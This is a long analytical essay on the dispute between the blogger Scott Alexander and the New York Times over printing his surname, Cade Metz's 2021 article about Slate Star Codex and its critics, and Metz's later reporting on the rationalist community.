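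Alexander cited NightJack, a blog by the British police officer Richard Horton that won the Orwell Prize for political writing. In 2009 The Times of London, which is unrelated to the New York paper, exposed Horton after hacking his email. According to Alexander, Horton's chief then forced him to delete the blog to keep his job. The case shows that exposing a blogger can harm the public as well as the blogger, though it has no bearing on whether the New York Times was consistent.

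Jackson thought the public had less at stake in Alexander's case than in Horton's. Horton was describing front-line police work, which he could do only because he was a police officer. Alexander wasn't a whistleblower and could have written SSC without being a psychiatrist. No one suggested that the New York Times had broken the law to find his name, either.

The closest comparison is with the New Yorker, because it covered the same man. In July 2020 it published *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media* (Lewis-Kraus, 2020), a long article about Alexander and his fight with the Times. Friedman, in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, found the piece "reasonably fair" and noted that it didn't give Alexander's real name. A serious magazine could evidently treat him as important without printing it. Lewis-Kraus had a reason to leave it out that Metz lacked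 at the start, since by July the dispute was about the surname and printing it would have meant taking a side. A biographical profile might also need a surname more than an article about a quarrel does. But the piece Metz had described to Alexander, about SSC as a gathering place for people in tech, doesn't sound very biographical.

Jackson also left the surname out of his article, although he had found it. Perry (2021), in *The Slate Star Codex saga proves a new blasphemy code is emerging*, still wouldn't use it the following February. Alexander had published it himself by then, so she was showing support more than protecting him.

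### Whether it was doxxing

Alexander called the plan doxxing from the start, and some Times employees objected that the word implies an intent to encourage harassment. Jackson noted that the word more often refers to posting the personal details of someone behind a social media account than to naming someone in a newspaper. 200 Proof Liberals took Alexander's side but hesitated over the word, because journalists often connect people's names with things those people would rather keep separate.

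The law doesn't settle whether the Times should print the surname. *Robby Soave on the New York Times / Slate Star Codex Controversy*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, pointed out that the Times's plan was legal and that no general law forbids doxxing. It added that "doxxing" has no really clear definition, except for narrow ones that cover things like social security and bank account numbers.

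Metz's plan in June 2020 to print Alexander's surname was doxxing if the word means publishing someone's identity against their will, but not if it requires an intent to harm. Alexander himself wrote that he didn't think anyone at the Times had borne him ill will, "at least not originally". Under the broader definition, a reporter who names a politician behind an anonymous account is also doxxing, and may be right to do it. Alexander's supporters therefore still had to show that printing his surname was wrong.

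The two sides also understood the word "doxxing" differently. Alexander was appealing to a norm of the early internet, where users could troll each other freely but "doxxing was beyond the pale". Reporters print people's full names every day, and many of them would have taken the word as an accusation of harassment.

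## The return as Astral Codex Ten and the article of February 2021

Alexander put the Slate Star Codex archive back online in July 2020 with comments switched off. While trying to restore it, he accidentally sent about three hundred emails to each of five thousand people. In September, less than three months after the deletion, he posted an update on the blog. The Times still hadn't told him whether it would run the article, but it had asked an acquaintance of his for an interview in August, so he didn't assume it had dropped the idea. With his surname all over Twitter, he now thought that staying anonymous was "a losing battle".

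### The relaunch and its costs

Alexander and his employer had agreed that he would gradually leave his job. He thought he might open a private practice and concentrate on medication, because he worried that a public figure could not ethically offer some kinds of psychotherapy. He was also negotiating with Substack, a platform where writers sell newsletter subscriptions. Substack had promised to defend its writers and was offering him a lot of money. It agreed to build him a comment section like SSC's and to let him keep almost everything free to read.

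Astral Codex Ten opened on 21 January 2021, and Alexander gave his surname near the end of the first post. He also announced Lorien Psychiatry, a practice meant to treat uninsured people for a quarter of the usual price. He wasn't accepting blog readers as patients, which dealt with part of the problem he had raised in June.

Alexander had been only partly right to fear for his job. The clinic did not push him out, and his relaunch post on Astral Codex Ten described it as "tentatively willing to try to make it work". He left because he doubted he could do psychotherapy well as a public figure, and because strangers were already phoning the clinic to try to get him fired. He also lost a five-figure sum in advertising and reader donations. Before publishing his full name, he asked more famous people and a police officer for security advice, and found the officer "aggressively unhelpful".

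Substack had predicted how much Alexander would earn from subscriptions, but he didn't believe the prediction. Substack therefore offered him a fixed share of the predicted sum as an advance, in exchange for the same share of his subscription income in the first year. In March he reported on Astral Codex Ten that subscriptions were already bringing in slightly more than Substack had predicted, so he would have earned a little more without the advance. He didn't publish the amount, but he gave the figures for Matthew Yglesias, a political journalist with a similar deal, who would keep $380,000 that year and would have made $775,000 without the advance.

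Some rationalists discussing Metz's interview with ZMD in 2024 thought that losing his anonymity had done Alexander no harm. One pointed out that none of the bad things he had predicted had happened. Others replied that he had quit his job and changed his life to prevent them, and that he could have moved to Substack whenever he liked. The replies are more convincing, because a bad employer doesn't get the credit when someone leaves and finds a better-paid job. But his recovery suggests that he had more to fall back on than most of the anonymous bloggers who wrote to him in sympathy.

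### Metz's reporting after the deletion

In August 2020 Metz interviewed Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, an early nonprofit concerned with AI risk. A transcript later appeared online. Metz wanted to know how people were connected, especially to Peter Thiel, the technology investor and Trump supporter. Vassar asked what he thought of Alexander's long posts about neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement whose best-known writer is Curtis Yarvin. Metz said he had read them, but instead of giving an opinion he asked how Yarvin's world overlapped with Silicon Valley.

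Vassar also asked Metz what he had learned about why a psychiatrist would feel threatened by an article with his real name in it. Metz answered that, depending on the decision, "we might even try to explain it in like a separate piece", but no such piece appeared. He also said that there was a lot of misinformation about the matter and that experienced journalists would get it right.

This answer suggests that the Times was still deciding about the surname two months after Metz had told Alexander that policy required it. It also suggests that Alexander was guessing when he said in January that the paper had "decided not to publish the article", since Metz was still reporting in August and nobody has produced an announcement that he stopped. The editors no longer had to decide about the surname once Alexander published it himself.

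### "Silicon Valley's Safe Space"

The article came out on 13 February 2021 under that title. Metz called SSC "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche" and argued that this psyche matters because technology companies make decisions that affect millions of people. He listed influential readers such as Paul Graham and Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told him the blog was essential reading among "the people inventing the future". Metz also quoted David Friedman on the wide range of opinion in the comments and added that the voices "included white supremacists and neo-fascists".

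Metz wrote that after the blog was deleted, he and his editor woke up to "a torrent of online abuse", and that readers of the blog shared his address and phone number on Twitter. His account is stronger evidence of harassment than the few hostile tweets that the blog's readers had argued about in June, because he received the abuse himself. If he was right about the address, some of the people protesting against doxxing did something worse than printing the blogger's surname.

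In his newsletter, Slow Boring, Yglesias reduced the article's main argument to a syllogism: some influential people in Silicon Valley like the blog, the blog has published views on race and gender that progressives dislike, and therefore Silicon Valley is a hotbed of racism and sexism. He objected that the conclusion doesn't follow, since people read plenty of things they disagree with. He added that the columnists Ross Douthat and Ezra Klein read the blog and that David Brooks had quoted Alexander in the Times, so by the same reasoning the blog would also reveal how opinion columnists think.

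In his newsletter, Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith estimated how many people in technology read SSC. He took the largest available count of committed readers, about 8,000 responses to the 2020 reader survey, and multiplied it by four to be generous. If all 32,000 readers had worked in technology in the Bay Area, they would have made up 8.3% of its 387,000 tech workers. Only about 40% of survey respondents worked with computers, which lowers the figure to about 3.3%, and many of them lived outside the Bay Area. Smith also noted that the internet industry gave 92% of its 2020 political donations to Democrats.

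Multiplying by four is a guess, but the real share would have to be many times larger for SSC to be typical reading in the industry. The calculation is less useful against the narrower claim that the blog mattered to a few very powerful people. Smith conceded that Altman and Graham were big fans. Newcomer defended the article on roughly these grounds. He argued that journalists look for clues in a blog that some technology leaders read because leading investors seldom explain their politics in public. He granted that this "can all seem a little specious", and it does, because Altman's praise shows that he valued the blog but not which of its ideas he accepted.

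### The Charles Murray passage

Critics most often discussed two sentences about the political scientist Charles Murray. In the first, Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray" in one post, and described Murray as having proposed a link between race and IQ in *The Bell Curve*. In the second, he wrote that Alexander had pointed out in another post that Murray believes Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people".

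The first post was about poverty. The paragraph that mentions Murray, which Alexander reprinted in his reply, does not mention race. In it, Alexander doubted that a 55-year-old trucker from Kentucky could learn to code, and said that Murray shared this doubt. He wrote of Murray, "His solution is a basic income guarantee, and I guess that's mine too."

Both of Metz's sentences are accurate, but together they mislead. A reader who learns that Alexander aligned himself with a man, and then only what that man thinks about race, will assume that they agreed about race. Metz could have prevented this by adding "on basic income" to the first sentence.

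Alexander somewhat understated his agreement with Murray when he wrote that the Times had caught them agreeing "that poverty was bad". He had also written that neither he nor Murray would "dare reduce all class differences to heredity", which implies that heredity explains some of them. Aaronson, who was defending him, called the position "hereditarian leftism", the view that people differ in inherited ability and that society should therefore support those who lose out. This view is about class, and many people who hold it reject Murray's views on race, but it is closer to Murray's usual subject than Alexander admitted.

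In 2024, ZMD told Metz that the passage was guilt by association. Metz agreed that a writer can quote someone on one subject without sharing all his views, but said, "It's also true that what I wrote was true." He said that Alexander and the rationalists often discussed these areas and that there was "this dancing around" them. Metz also said he had a lot of reporting behind the story that didn't necessarily make it into print.

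Metz may well have been right that the subject kept coming up, but he could have written that and cited posts in which it did. Yglesias found it odd that Metz had chosen the Murray post, because it isn't hard to find Alexander saying controversial things about race. Yglesias's example was a post on charity in which Alexander imagined that a Black Lives Matter campaign on Twitter with five million participants had completely stopped police from harming unarmed Black people. Alexander estimated that this would save 2,000 lives over twenty years, or one life for every 2,500 participants, and that each participant could do as much good by giving a dollar to a malaria charity. Many Times readers would have disliked that argument, which Alexander actually believed.

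After the article was published, Topher Brennan, a former correspondent of Alexander's, posted screenshots of what he said was a private email from 2014. According to Newcomer, the email described a strategy of quietly engaging with reactionaries while keeping a public distance from them, and suggested some sympathy with "human biodiversity", a term for theories of inherited group differences that many people consider racist. Brennan later deleted the screenshots but told Newcomer that they were "100% real". When Newcomer asked Alexander whether he contested the email, Alexander declined to comment, saying he didn't want more pieces about himself.

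If the email is genuine, it supports Metz's impression that Alexander was more guarded in public than in private. It doesn't justify the Murray passage, because a journalist's evidence has to support the sentence he prints, and the post Metz cited was about basic income.

### The other complaints

Alexander made three more specific complaints. One was about Metz's statement that Alexander had described "some feminists" as something close to Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Alexander replied that he had meant a particular group in 2014, whom he accused of bullying people until they became suicidal. By 2017 he had crossed the sentence out and added a note asking people to stop quoting it out of context. The phrase "some feminists" is fair enough, but Metz should have mentioned that Alexander had crossed the sentence out.

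Another dispute concerned women in technology. Alexander had written about studies suggesting that women are scarce in the industry mainly because they lose interest in computing by high school, where classes are already about 80% male. He denied that this made him an enemy of women in the field. In *My New Band Is*, a defence of the Times, Spiers replied that girls don't simply lose interest, and pointed to peer pressure, a lack of role models and harsher punishment for failure. This is a substantive disagreement, and a reporter was entitled to cover it.

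Metz also connected Alexander's post to the memo that got James Damore fired from Google, and wrote that Damore had attributed the low number of women in technical jobs to "biological differences, not anything else". Robby Soave objected in Reason that Damore had used phrases like "may in part explain". Metz's sentence appears to be false, although Aaronson had said that the trouble with the article was insinuation and not false statements.

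The last complaint was about links to right-wing figures such as Thiel. Alexander didn't dispute that he had some. He had met Thiel once, at a party, and exchanged about two sentences with him, and he had written a 30,000-word condemnation of another of the people Metz named. He added that he was a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden. He argued that most people are a few acquaintances away from a Trump supporter, which is true but doesn't answer the separate question of who was commenting on his blog.

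Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox and a reader of SSC, objected to how Metz had paraphrased her. He wrote that she felt "discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair", which makes her sound as if she wanted him to ignore the critics. Piper told ZMD she had said that she wasn't a fan of journalism that finds one person on each side and stops there, because reporters should work out what is true. She and Metz had been discussing whether SSC was a gateway to right-wing extremism, and she had suggested that he check the blog's annual survey, compare it with surveys of other groups, and look at traffic to right-wing sites.

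Metz told ZMD that he had checked everything with Piper before publication and that she complained only afterwards. Both accounts could be true, since a source may approve a sentence over the phone and dislike it in print. But Piper had offered him ways to test the most serious suggestion in his article, and the paraphrase presented her advice as a complaint about fairness.

### Whether the article was retaliation

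In January Alexander had written that the profile was not going to be a hit piece, "at least not at first", and that he had "no remaining beef" with the Times. In February he wrote that the paper had misrepresented him in retaliation for his protest. He said people "in the know" had warned him that it would publish something as negative as possible once it had an excuse. He also suspected that Metz hadn't wanted to write the piece and that others at the paper had pressured him.

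The warnings must have come before Alexander returned, because he gave them as a reason for quitting his job and improving his security. He hadn't mentioned them in January, when he told readers that the Times had done the right thing. Perhaps he was being diplomatic, or hadn't taken them seriously. He didn't name the people who had warned him or say how they knew.

There is better evidence that the story changed. According to Aaronson, the published article never mentioned the rationalists' early warnings about Covid, which had helped attract Metz to the subject. Aaronson had also told Metz that Alexander, by treating right-wing views charitably, had talked some of his readers out of voting for Trump, and that didn't appear either. Metz's switch to hostile sources after the deletion, which Alexander had described in January, also suggests that the story changed.

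Spiers thought the retaliation theory was plausible only to people in a tiny bubble. In 17 years in journalism she had seen only one piece assigned to be negative, a celebrity gossip item at a Rupert Murdoch tabloid. When she edited the New York Observer, its owner, Jared Kushner, asked her for hit pieces and she refused. She argued that people who aren't used to press coverage often mistake a negative article for a malicious one, and that reporters sometimes oversimplify to keep a piece short. Her experience is useful evidence, but she overreached when she wrote that people at the Times were "not thinking about Scott or the site at all". That may have been true in May 2020. By the end of June his supporters had flooded an editor's inbox and Times employees were arguing about him on Slack, and Metz later recalled "countless discussions" of his case.

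Will Wilkinson, a writer with friends among the rationalists, gave a more sympathetic account of how the article turned negative. He asked readers to imagine the affair from Metz's side. Metz proposes an ordinary story, his subject panics and deletes his own website, and a crowd attacks Metz for doing his job. In Wilkinson's telling, any reporter would wonder what the man was hiding and would look first at the posts about feminists, race and reactionaries, because a psychiatrist might not want his patients to find them. Wilkinson admitted that this account of Metz's thinking was "sheer speculation".

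His account fits the evidence well, including the shift in Metz's questions. But it partly supports Alexander, because it means the article had a negative focus because of the protest, though not out of a wish to punish him.

Tanner Greer suggested in The Scholar's Stage that the article could have gone wrong even if the protest had not influenced it. He thought it misrepresented the blog because reporters choose a frame for a story and then select facts to fit it. He quoted a former Times editor who recalled that the paper's reporters "scrambled to match stories" with what staff called "the narrative". Greer believed that in these years the narrative was about racial and gender inequality. A reporter looking for stories on that theme would have noticed Murray and Damore even if Alexander had never deleted his blog. One editor's memories are weak evidence for a theory about a whole newspaper,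 but the theory doesn't require anyone to have lied or held a grudge.

All of these explanations predict a negative article, so its tone can't show that retaliation is the right one. The timing is also weak evidence. The Times published three weeks after Alexander returned, which might suggest it had been waiting for a chance to retaliate, but his return also made the story newsworthy again and removed the dispute that had delayed it. Yglesias thought the article was terrible but still found Alexander's view of it too conspiratorial. Alexander's deletion of the blog probably made the article more hostile, but there is no good evidence that anyone at the Times set out to punish him.

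The idea that Metz wrote the article under pressure seems the weakest. When Newcomer asked him about the reaction, Metz replied that anyone who had read the story should "read it again". Three years later he told ZMD that he had tried very hard to describe the community accurately and felt he had succeeded.

### Metz and the rationalists since 2021

Many rationalists stopped talking to Metz. When the article came out, Aaronson wrote that he would gladly speak to him again, but his readers soon persuaded him not to. By 15 February, Aaronson was calling the article a "hit piece" (Aaronson, 2021, *Archive for February, 2021*). In 2024, ZMD told Metz that people in his circles advised against speaking to "Cade Metz specifically", whom they considered unusually hostile and untrustworthy. ZMD talked to him anyway, on the condition that either of them could publish what the other said.

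They met again on 12 August 2025, eight days after the Times published Metz's "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion". The article covered Lighthaven, a rationalist venue in Berkeley, and the community's winter celebration, the Secular Solstice. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD (2025) objected to the phrase "near-religious concerns about A.I." because the adjective seemed to add opinion but no information. He was more bothered by the audio commentary, where Metz called the belief that AI will soon match the human brain "an argument based on faith".

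ZMD answered that people had written hundreds of thousands of words arguing for this belief, and that an uncertain argument is different from a leap of faith. He cited METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which had found that the length of the tasks these systems could complete was doubling every seven months. He also mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who put the existential threat above 50% and hadn't got the idea from rationalist blogs. Metz replied that trends sometimes stop, and that nobody knew how to build such a system even though some people were promising one within a year or two. He also said the trend lines were logarithmic, not exponential, which is wrong if the doubling time is constant.

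"We're just saying the same thing," Metz said at one point, but they weren't quite. In conversation he defended the claim that nobody knew how to get there, which was reasonable to tell readers in 2025, but in the commentary he had made a much stronger one. The wording of the Murray passage also suggested more than Metz could support. One reader of the interview pointed out that "near-religious" sounds less insulting to the wider Times readership, many of whom are religious, and that a reporter who wanted to annoy rationalists and still look even-handed to everyone else would choose this metaphor. "Faith" is harder to read as neutral, because Metz contrasted it with "hard evidence".

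The 2025 article also gives some reason to doubt the retaliation charge. Metz still described the rationalists in a way they found slanted, although nobody had deleted a blog or organised a petition that summer. A simpler explanation is that this is how he sees them, though a grudge could last four years.

Alexander continued to write and kept his readers, who hold regular meetups in about two hundred cities, according to a 2026 article in *Harper's*. In 2025, under the name Scott Alexander, he worked with the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others on *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how artificial intelligence might develop over the following two years.
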